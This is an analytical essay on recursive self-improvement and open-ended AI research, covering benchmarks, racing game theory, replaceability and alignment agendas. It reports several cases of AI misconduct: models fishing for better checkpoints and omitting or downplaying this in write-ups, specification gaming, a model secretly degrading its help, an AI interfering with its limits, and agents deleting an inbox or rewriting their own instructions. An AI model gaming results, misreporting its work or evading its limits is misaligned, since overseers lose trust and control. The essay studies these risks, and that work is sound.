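Both models then made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs to get a good score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

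Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

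This was a directed search, because each agent had a score to beat and nothing rewarded it for exploring. Epoch didn't run an open-ended alternative for comparison, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. Advocates of open-ended search could argue, perhaps rightly, that directed agents should fail at this kind of task, but an archive of stepping stones wouldn't obviously help an agent that can't implement a method from its description. The test also covers just one invention.

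Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. Researchers who already have ideas can hand the engineering to agents and move much faster, even if the agents rarely have a good idea themselves. METR also had data on unreleased models, which may be better at this than the ones Epoch could use. When someone has specified the problem well, agents also do much better, as Anthropic's did in the weak-teacher experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

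### Recursive's records

Recursive is the company most publicly committed to open-ended self-improvement, so its results should best show what the approach adds. In July 2026 it claimed to have outperformed years of human optimization. The claim appears to be based on the three benchmark records it published in June.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
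| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Make 235 pieces of graphics-chip code run efficiently (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The claim fits the speedrun best, but the improvement there was under 3%. That is still impressive, because the record was already heavily optimized and the easy gains are presumably gone. On NanoChat, Recursive compared its system with a public project by several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents, so the baseline wasn't purely human.

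A second NanoChat experiment is more informative about the search. Recursive started its system from a plain, unoptimized design, and the system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. The best solutions combined many changes, including changes to the model's architecture, short-term memory and training settings. The company acknowledges that the underlying language models may have already known many of the public techniques, so the system may have skillfully combined known ideas more than it discovered new ones.

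Recursive's system is partly open-ended. It "harnesses principles of open-ended algorithms", running many lines of research at once and combining promising branches. But people choose its target, and Recursive picked these benchmarks for their clear metrics and fast feedback. The system also set its records by improving small language models and chip code, not itself. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Recursive's Richard Socher made a similar distinction between genuinely self-improving research systems and short optimization runs on tasks like NanoChat.

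Socher's argument for the company's strategy doesn't depend much on open-endedness either. In Amazon's July announcement, he calls recursive self-improvement the clearest path to superintelligence because "AI is code, and AI can code," an argument any laboratory with a good coding agent could make.

### How much the open-ended part contributes

To find out whether open-ended methods are driving AI self-improvement, researchers would have to compare the same model, on the same budget, with and without the open-ended components. Hyperagents made this comparison on a small scale and found little or no progress without the archive. It is unclear whether anyone has done so for a system that competes with the best human work.

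The closest available comparison is between two ways of running an archive. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system for the same chip-code benchmark that Recursive used. The system archives every correct program along with its ancestry. A language model reads the archive, picks a parent or a new design, and gives each of many parallel agents one direction to try. By November 11, the system ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards.

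Dumoulin also tested a conventional version, in which a fixed formula decided which branch to extend. In the same amount of time, the language model's choices led to better results on 35 of 38 problems, because the system made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Over a thousand agents ran at once, and Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable measurements limited such a search, not the number of agents. This finding counts against the more ambitious hopes for open-ended search. If measurement is the bottleneck even for chip code, where a computer can check correctness and time the result, it should limit progress much more in fields where nobody knows how to score a discovery.

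Directed agents with no such archive have come fairly close to human records. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related speedrun. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%, and the older GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% with one agent program and 45.8% with another. The runs weren't a controlled comparison, but the choice of model seems to have mattered far more than the choice of agent program.

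Fable 5 was far ahead of Sol here but behind it on Epoch's test, where Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Success at improving a well-known score evidently doesn't guarantee success at inventing a method, and most published evidence on self-improvement is about improving well-known scores.

| Case | What the search aimed at | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's research, as METR assessed it | Better models | Unknown, though the public evidence concerns well-specified tasks |
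| Epoch AI's test | Beating a baseline score | Directed |
| Recursive's records | Three fixed scores | Partly open-ended |
| CompoundingKernel | Faster chip code | Partly open-ended |
| Prime Intellect's runs | Closing in on a human record | Directed |

These classifications are judgments, because the formal definition depends on an observer's prediction errors and none of the published results include measurements of them. The two partly open-ended systems might meet the definition for a while, since an engineer could be surprised by each new program and learn from it. But if the engineer is tracking how fast the programs run, the surprises must end once the code is as fast as the hardware allows.

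On this evidence, open-ended methods are a useful part of some self-improving systems but probably not the main cause of the current speed-up. That weakens the case for joining the field to influence self-improvement, and the case for slowing only this field. It also means that people who study the failures of self-improvement should look at directed systems too. For example, the title of one LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports both a record and cheating on a task with a single fixed goal, training an image classifier as fast as possible.

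This conclusion could change if agents keep getting better at engineering. A shortage of new ideas may then limit progress, and open-ended search is meant to supply them.

### People still choose the goals and the measures

Some doubt that "self-improvement" is the right name for any of this. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes forty years in which researchers let machines change more and more of themselves. Systems first revised their own outputs and memories, then their parameters, their feedback signals, the software around the model, and finally their training data and environments. But people still set the goals and checks, and held the authority to evaluate.

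The survey's second objection is that an improved system may be no better at making the next improvement. It cites AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions. These did better on unfamiliar tasks and cheated less, but nobody showed that they were better at improving another version. The survey is also cautious about OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of questions or the weights, and the index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, not whether the gains compound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

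The second objection is slightly overstated, because the improvement procedures that evolved in the Hyperagents experiments also worked on a new kind of task. But the survey is right that no published system has shown improvement that keeps accelerating by itself.

The first objection is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because a process can move very quickly even when a person chooses its goal. People can choose a goal such as "train a better model" and leave nearly everything else to machines. Anthropic says that by June people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. Those few decisions may be the most important, and The Decoder reports that Claude was handling incremental work between major shifts in approach.

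*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* draws a different lesson from similar facts. It argues that AI will speed up its own development as people automate one research task after another, from reading the literature to designing experiments, and that the old picture of a single intelligence rewriting itself was wrong about the mechanism. On that view, someone who waits for a machine with its own goals before worrying could miss the whole process. Even before the 2026 results, experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, records their disagreements at a July 2025 workshop.

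Humans also have to keep control of the measures. Huxiu recommends keeping the evaluator and permissions outside the system's control, using hidden tests, and giving humans a veto. Hyperagents, however, describes loosening such restrictions as promising.

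## Whether the research would go ahead without safety-minded people

Clune takes part in building self-improving AI partly because he thinks it is inevitable, and many people who work at AI laboratories say something similar. The word runs together three claims:

- Somebody will build self-improving AI eventually.
- If one person stays out, nothing changes.
- The outcome is safer if a careful person builds it.

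Someone can accept that self-improving AI will arrive eventually and still reject the rest of the argument. Suppose it would arrive in 2035 without a certain company's work and in 2031 with it. Alignment researchers would then have four fewer years because of that company. And if a careless rival is going to build it too, a careful company's system doesn't make the rival's any safer.

Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. That forecast is less certain than the word "inevitable" suggests, though it is compatible with self-improving AI arriving eventually. It is also a forecast for a world in which Clune's company Recursive and many others are trying to build it. Estimating what one company contributes would require a second forecast for a world without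 that company.

Zitong Yang, who had just completed a dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, was more doubtful. Yang told Schlak that AI still depends on people to choose its tasks and judge its results, and was unsure whether that would ever change. A few months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes it more plausible that self-improving AI will eventually arrive. Still, Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls for lack of new ideas, chips or electricity, though the company thinks this unlikely.

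Believing that the research is inevitable can also help make it happen. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If every able researcher joins because they think the result is certain, the field will have plenty of people to produce it.

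### Technologies that people have held back

People have confidently predicted before that research would go ahead whoever refused to do it. In 1996 researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, and President Clinton responded with a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes Richard Seed, who wanted to clone people, as saying in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born.

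Seed reasoned as many AI developers do, but the incentives to clone a person were much weaker. A cloned child gives a country no advantage over its rivals, and few parents want one. Attempts to clone animals also failed far more often than they succeeded, so anyone who tried it on people would have risked obvious harm to a mother and child. Human cloning shows that a prediction of inevitability can be wrong for decades, but it doesn't show that people will hold back when they have a lot to gain.

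Biological weapons are a harder test. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The treaty didn't stop a determined government, but most countries seem never to have built an arsenal. It probably helped that the weapons were hard to control and that the strongest powers had nuclear weapons instead.

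AI has the same problem with secrecy. Anthropic points out that developers could hide a training run far more easily than a government could hide a missile silo, and that anyone who continued while others paused might take the lead.

Matthijs Maas has looked for restraint more systematically. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argues that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation. Such a list shows that restraint happens but not how often, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried to hold back and couldn't. Some technologies also stall for reasons other than restraint. Early electric cars, for example, probably lost to petrol cars because of their batteries.

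AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* looks for technologies that were not pursued even though somebody had a large incentive. Its most impressive example is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by releasing particles that cool the earth. The piece estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet large countries have so far held back. But those benefits are decades away and spread across the world, while an AI company could profit within months. A companion piece, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, adds case studies of nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. People hesitated over both but didn't give up either, so these cases are better evidence for delay than for permanent restraint, though delay may be all a safety researcher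 needs.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) retells the story of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, which is closer to Clune's position. In 1939 Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause a huge explosion. He vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. The physics would have come out without Rotblat, but the German threat that led him to join the race was smaller than he had feared, and he left the Manhattan Project after realizing this.

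### What one person's absence changes

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same work at about the same time if one person chose not to. All the numbers in the following illustrative calculation are invented.

Suppose that a researcher's work would bring dangerous capability forward by 10 days, and that others would do 90% of that work at the same time anyway. If the researcher stays out, capability arrives one day later. Staying out therefore achieves only a tenth of what the researcher might have thought, but it does achieve something. Joining is better only if the safety the researcher adds, minus what a replacement would have added, is worth more than that day:

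$$S - S' > (1-f)\,C.$$

Here $C$ is the researcher's contribution to capability, $f$ is the share of it that others would make at the same time, $S$ is the researcher's contribution to safety and $S'$ is the replacement's. As in the model with two dates, a day of alignment progress cancels a day of capability progress.

If the researcher would bring alignment forward by 3 days and the replacement would bring it forward by 1, joining gains 2 days and loses 1. If the replacement would manage 2.5 days, joining gains only half a day and still loses 1, so the researcher should stay out. People who cite replaceability often apply it only to capability, arguing that others would build the system anyway but nobody else would make it safe. That can be true where good engineers are plentiful and safety-minded ones are rare, but it needs evidence, because a company that wanted a safety researcher would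 presumably have hired another if this one had declined.

The inequality also overstates the case for joining in two ways. First, it ignores what the researcher would do otherwise. Someone who could bring alignment forward by 2 days at a university has to count those 2 days against joining. Second, a company can fill a job without the field replacing the researcher. If the new hire leaves a similar job at another laboratory, that laboratory now has a vacancy, and so on. Unless somebody enters from outside, the field ends up one researcher short, so $f$ is lower than it looks from inside one company.

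The answer can be very different for a person who founded the field.

| | Junior hire | Scarce founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability brought forward ($C$) | 10 days | 300 days |
| Share others would do at the same time ($f$) | 90% | 40% |
| Delay if this person abstains | 1 day | 180 days |
| Safety a replacement would add ($S'$) | 2 days | 20 days |
| Safety this person must add to justify joining | Over 3 days | Over 200 days |

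A founder has more influence over safety too, because founders hire people and choose a system's default settings. But the claim that "someone else would do it" applies much better to a junior hire than to a founder, although its most prominent proponents are founders. Founders can also become easier to replace over time. In 2019 hardly anyone else was working on algorithms that generate their own training environments. Now that the ideas are public and investors are interested, Clune's absence would probably matter less than it would have then.

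### How few people lead the field

Open-endedness research is still a small field by AI standards. *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, says that many of Recursive's eight founders specialize in it. GV, one of Recursive's main investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four of the company's employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

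These people have changed employers often. Clune was at Uber in 2019 and later worked at OpenAI. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described him as holding posts at both the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, and within a year he had co-founded Recursive. His co-founder Tim Rocktäschel was a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and a professor at University College London (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon lists Meta, Salesforce and Uber among the founders' other former employers. A single laboratory that declined to do this research would have had limited effect, because the researchers are harder to replace than the laboratory and could take their ideas elsewhere.

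How hard safety-minded researchers would be to replace depends on which work they avoid. Many organizations want AI to improve itself. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, Conitzer names three young companies, Ricursive Intelligence (a different company from Recursive), Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Universities also supply new researchers. Yang, for example, defended his dissertation in March 2026 and was due to start at OpenAI in June. For a junior researcher working on self-improvement in general, a replaceability estimate of around 90% is believable.

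Fewer groups work on open-ended search. Sakana AI is the obvious second one. In 2024 it worked with Oxford and Cambridge on a project in which a language model used repeated rounds of variation to invent and write a new method for training language models. But Sakana AI also helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it is partly the same group of people and doesn't count as independent. AlphaEvolve is better evidence that others would have done the work, because Google DeepMind announced it in the same month as the Darwin Gödel Machine and outsiders built open versions within months. However, AlphaEvolve optimizes towards a score that a user supplies, so it is weaker evidence that others would have pursued systems that choose their own problems.

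If the field's leading people had all stayed out, open-ended search would probably be some way behind where it is now, but self-improvement through coding agents would be about as advanced.

### A game between two builders

A laboratory or government, unlike an individual, has a rival that may respond to what it does. At an October 2026 event on self-improvement held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, some people described the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead although both would be better off if neither did. Others disagreed. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory and attended the event, wrote down a simple game to see who was right.

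In Conitzer's model, two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1 from its own system and nothing from the other's. Each process that starts does expected damage $r$ to both parties equally. Conitzer considers one extreme where the damage from two processes adds up and another where it doesn't add up at all, for instance because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does.

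| You | The other party | Your payoff if damage adds up | Your payoff if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Starts | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| Start | Abstains | $1-r$ | $1-r$ |
| Abstain | Starts | $-r$ | $-r$ |
| Abstain | Abstains | 0 | 0 |

If damage adds up, starting changes your payoff by $1-r$ whatever the other party does. The result depends on how large $r$ is:

- Below ½, both parties start, and both are better off than if neither had.
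- Between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At $r=¾$, both start and each loses ½, when restraint would have cost them nothing.
- Above 1, starting hurts the party that does it, so both abstain without any agreement.

The people who called the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma were right only if the risk is moderate. Most people at the event thought it was far higher. If so, there is no dilemma, because a well-informed selfish company would stop by itself.

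The result is more worrying if damage doesn't add up, because a race can then be stable even when each party would have left the technology alone if it had been the only one able to build it. When $r=1.5$ and the other party abstains, you get 0 by abstaining and −½ by starting, so restraint is stable. But if the other party starts, you lose 1½ by abstaining and only ½ by starting too, so a race is also stable. This fits the common argument that the danger is there anyway, so we might as well have the benefits.

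Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbors who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well too, since that won't change whether the house burns down. He thinks it would be odd for the neighbors to end up in this position, and that the most likely explanation is habit. They used to light tiny, harmless candles and carried on when only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

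How sure must you be of the other party before restraint makes sense? If damage doesn't add up and the other party starts with probability $q$, abstaining gives you $-rq$ on average and starting gives you $1-r$. Abstaining is better when

$$q < 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

At $r=1.5$, a party should hold back only if the chance that the other party starts is below a third. At $r=10$, it should hold back even if that chance is almost 90%. A party therefore needs strong assurance that the other won't start if it thinks the danger is moderate, but very little if it thinks the danger is extreme.

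Anthropic's stated policy is roughly the game's best strategy for a party that is unsure of its rivals. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and says pausing alone would mainly change who leads. A joint pause would be hard to arrange because several laboratories in different countries would have to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.

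An agreement with penalties could make restraint stable as well as reassure people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $r=¾$, a party gains only ¼ by starting, so any reliable penalty larger than ¼ would be enough.

The game's two players are equally dangerous, so it can't show whether a careful builder improves the outcome. It also treats starting as pressing a single button, which Conitzer admits is a simplification. Its main limitation is that it assumes the players know $r$, when Conitzer doubts that anyone does.

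### When the most optimistic party decides

Disagreement about the risk leads to bad decisions even among people who want only the common good. If any one of several parties can take a step alone, the party that values the step most will decide for everyone, and that party is the most likely to have overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, a project has a true value $V$. Each of $N$ parties estimates it with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If $F$ gives the probability that an error falls below a certain size, the chance that at least one party goes ahead with a harmful project is

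$$1 - F(-V)^N.$$

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single party goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but AI companies stand to make money, which presumably makes such a mistake more likely.

The number of parties able to do this research therefore matters. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. The result was poor because he had so little computing power. For now, the need for computing power limits serious attempts at self-improvement to a few companies. Sakana AI hopes to make self-improvement work with modest computing power, which would let many more parties decide on their own whether to pursue it.

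Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The parties can share their evidence, or they can defer to a vote or an existing institution. A party that can't communicate with the others can demand a wider margin before it acts. In one version of their model, the sensible margin is 0.54 standard deviations with two parties and one standard deviation with four. American microbiologists did something like the second remedy in 1974, when they agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

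Clune was in this situation in 2019 when he decided to publicize AI-generating algorithms. He shared his reasoning with people who disagreed, but then acted on his own judgment, and nobody could reverse the decision.

Critics have raised two objections to the argument. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem, so it isn't a flaw in collective action as such. That is right, and it is why the wider margin works, but making that allowance requires people to know roughly how many others could act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues had raised this objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. They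 reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither reply settles the historical question. For self-improving AI, though, the average record of mavericks matters less than whether people could recover from one bad mistake.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the party with the lowest opinion of it can block it. A worldwide pause would need everyone's agreement, so its supporters should expect it to fail more often than its merits justify.

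### Whether a careful builder makes the outcome safer

Being careful only helps if people know which precautions work. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer joined a group that filled a spreadsheet with conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security first. Others were as broad as understanding how to align more advanced systems, and one was to make sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because the participants were imagining quite different outcomes. If people who work on these risks can't agree on the conditions, a careful founder may not know which precautions to take.

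There is decent evidence that cautious researchers change how a project runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a sandbox from the start, after some of its researchers had seen The AI Scientist interfere with its own limits. It is much less clear whether safety-minded employees change what a company decides to build.

*Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, from the high-impact career advice organization 80,000 Hours, counted the chance to shape a laboratory's approach as a reason to join and the risk of doing substantial harm as a reason not to. A year later, Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events had made the organization more concerned, but that it still thought some people should take such jobs, depending on the role and the company. A much harsher post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argues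 that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling", and that pressure within a laboratory distorts what its employees do. If so, even $S$ could be negative for some safety jobs. These are informed opinions about incentives, but none compares a company's decisions with and without its safety staff.

In the clearest recent reversal, outside pressure led a laboratory to drop a measure meant to slow self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would silently give less effective help with certain AI research, out of concern about recursive self-improvement. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that secretly corrupted its answers, and reports that Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread outrage among researchers. There seems to be no public case of employees persuading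 a laboratory to delay or cancel a self-improving system. Such a case would be much better evidence for joining a laboratory.

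## How far alignment research agendas cover open-ended learning

Alignment researchers noticed open-ended systems early and have studied several of their dangers under other names, so these dangers may be less neglected than they appear. Sheth and colleagues call the risks of open-ended AI "underexplored" and think existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough on their own. If they are right and hardly anyone in the field is working on safety, one more researcher could achieve a lot, which is an argument for joining it.

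### How alignment researchers received Clune's proposal

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field, made Clune's 2019 paper the only highlight of its 63rd issue. Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, thought that growing computing power made AI-generating algorithms a natural approach to try. He also saw in them a danger that already worried alignment researchers. This was mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that does its own searching and planning, possibly towards a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. Researchers usually discussed this as an accident, but Shah pointed out that Clune's approach was nearly the same thing done on purpose. He regretted that the paper called for deep engagement with safety researchers without offering ideas for reducing the risks.

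In the comments, a reader could not fit the approach into any of the "success stories" that alignment researchers then had for AI. The phrase comes from Wei Dai, who had listed five:

- an autonomous superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values
- a tool that people use for one decisive act
- an assistant that follows its user's wishes and can compete with less obedient AI
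- limited AI that improves people's lives while world powers hold back anything stronger
- AI research assistants that help to reach one of the other four

The reply's author was pessimistic about the paper as written, mainly because it described a sudden jump, but expected something more gradual. The search would produce better and better learning algorithms until one tried to deceive people and failed. People would then fix the problem, abandon the approach or use it only for less capable systems. That could lead to something like the fourth story.

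It isn't certain who wrote these two comments. Dai most likely wrote the question, which relies on his list, and Shah most likely wrote the reply, since Dai credited him with the fourth story.

The fit is poor partly because, as *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?* observes, Dai's list mostly describes the form AI ends up taking rather than how the world gets there. An AI-generating algorithm is a way of getting there, and it could in principle lead to any of the list's five success stories. The reader's question was still a good one, because nobody had explained how to steer the process towards any of them.

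The reply has held up fairly well so far. Published self-improving systems have advanced in visible steps, and researchers caught some of them cheating. However, the caught cases don't show how many deceptions succeeded. The reply also depends on developers stopping or limiting the approach if they can't fix it. Dai's version of the fourth story needed strong global coordination for that reason, while Shah thought the world might or might not need it.

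Commenters also debated whether the approach could work at all. Shah suspected that building a sufficiently complex simulated world would be harder than it seemed. One reader disagreed, estimating that Minecraft took at most about 25 developers working for ten years and noting that one person had written its core in two years of spare time. The reader argued that a competent team with $10–100 million could therefore build a rich enough world. Another reader cited Paul Christiano's view that most of the complexity in evolution came from other organisms, and a simulation full of competing agents would provide that complexity without extra design work.

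In a separate online discussion of Clune's paper, someone raised a danger that would arise even without a jump in ability. Evolving an agent takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever succeeded could use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies. Another person replied that the agents might be so weak that even that many copies would be barely competitive. Nobody in that short exchange proposed a way to align such a system.

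So discussion of the approach did not lead to a research programme. Two years later the Alignment Newsletter highlighted *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, in which DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents to play games they had never seen. This shows that alignment researchers were still following the field, but not that they were working on its safety problems.

### An older agenda that already covers much of the problem

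*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, shaped much of the technical work that followed. It lists five ways in which a machine learning system can cause accidents, none of them explicitly about open-endedness. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Joel Lehman, who helped invent novelty search, showed how each can arise when a program evolves its solutions. Evolutionary programs usually use a score called a fitness function to choose which candidates to breed, so Lehman's versions mostly concern directed search. The last column below adds what seems to change when the search is open-ended.

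| Problem | Lehman's version for evolution | What an open-ended search changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The score rewards reaching a goal but ignores damage done on the way | There may be no goal, so someone has to define damage separately |
| Reward hacking | A robot paid for each mess it cleans makes new messes | The search can exploit its measure of novelty instead |
| Scalable oversight | Human judgment is accurate but expensive, and a simple score is cheap but crude | People find the products harder to judge as they become more novel |
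| Safe exploration | The program must learn without catastrophic mistakes along the way | Trying unfamiliar things is the purpose of the search |
| Distributional shift | The system meets situations that were missing from its training | The search creates the new situations itself |

All five problems still apply to open-ended learning, and most of them get harder. A researcher who has worked on any of them could help an open-endedness laboratory. The charge that this work neglects open-ended learning is mostly about its vocabulary.

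Lehman also thought that evolutionary methods could help alignment. Searches that reward diversity might produce varied tests that expose rare failures, as Rainbow Teaming later did for chatbots. Natural evolution might also supply ideas. For example, animals have both curiosity and fear, which together let a young animal explore without too much risk of being killed.

### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

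More recent agendas are broader than the 2016 list. The best known include Google DeepMind's approach to technical safety, the Singapore Consensus (a statement of research priorities by scientists from many countries), Anthropic's recommended research directions and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment agenda. Governments use the International AI Safety Report 2026, which is more a review of the evidence than an agenda, to see which risks experts take seriously.

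| Document | How it divides the subject | Where open-ended systems would fit best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete Problems (2016) | Five kinds of accident | All five |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks | Misalignment, or structural risks where many agents interact |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them afterwards | Control, since the system keeps changing |
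| Anthropic (2025) | Mostly methods, such as overseeing models more capable than their supervisors | Oversight and monitoring |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Mostly academic disciplines, such as complexity theory and game theory | Game theory, for agents that evolve together |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Capabilities, risks and risk management | Loss of control |

None of these documents has open-endedness as a main division. That is weak evidence of neglect, because the text under such broad headings could still cover a great deal of work on it. A claim that today's agendas omit open-ended systems would need evidence from their detailed proposals, which Sheth and colleagues' general comparison with "conventional AI safety" doesn't provide.

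Automated alignment research is one of the most likely places for an agenda to discuss open-ended search, but even this topic can get little space. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a commenter on Google DeepMind's approach recalls a section on misalignment but describes AI-driven alignment research as not very salient in the paper, although the paper does mention it. The company's own open-endedness researchers had published their case for pursuing safety and open-endedness together a year earlier.

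### What frameworks with a fixed objective leave out

Sheth and colleagues object more specifically that conventional alignment assumes a fixed objective and a model that changes little after testing. They are right about much of the practical work, since a laboratory typically tests a finished model and then releases it.

To show how a test result can go out of date, they use an estimate of risk. Let $A_{t'}$ be something the system will produce at a later time $t'$, let $h$ be the harm it does, and let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$. The estimated risk is

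$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t],$$

and the observer accepts the product if this is no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. Sheth and colleagues say that safety certification fails when there is a still later time $t^*$ such that

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

So one safe product doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. But both estimates here belong to the observer at time $t$, who already expects the later product to be too risky and could simply plan to stop the run before then. A nastier failure would be

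$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

In that case the observer expects the later product to be safe and discovers that it is unsafe only when it arrives. This is close to the problem of distributional shift, except that the system causes the shift. Sheth and colleagues give a corresponding formula for alignment, but acknowledge that the formula doesn't follow from novelty and learnability, because it also requires a measure of how well a product fits human values.

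Sheth and colleagues' complaint is less convincing as a description of alignment theory. They cite earlier alignment work on systems that internalize goals different from their incentives, and their main analogy, human evolution, has long been a standard illustration of that problem. Theorists worried about this problem well before anyone built a language-model agent that could edit itself.

The real incidents in their paper show what existing research covers and what it doesn't. An agent called OpenClaw was working on a user's email when its memory filled up. To make room, it compressed its records and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so this was an ordinary failure of oversight and memory, which researchers could study without a theory of open-endedness.

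Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behavior. Nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Because the agent was changing its own instructions, a test run before the change would have been little guide to its behavior two weeks later. This case is closer to what Sheth and colleagues fear, though nothing suggests that the agent was searching for novelty.

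### Why the subject got so little attention by name

The simplest explanation is that the systems were too weak to matter until about 2024. Lehman describes the typical experiment of the time, in which a simulated wheeled robot moves around an enclosure containing only walls and a few objects needed for the task. The robot has nothing valuable to break, so negative side effects are often impossible by definition. Researchers could debug a faulty score as many times as they liked, and a failure wasted only time and computing power. This explains well why people in evolutionary computing seldom had to think about safety.

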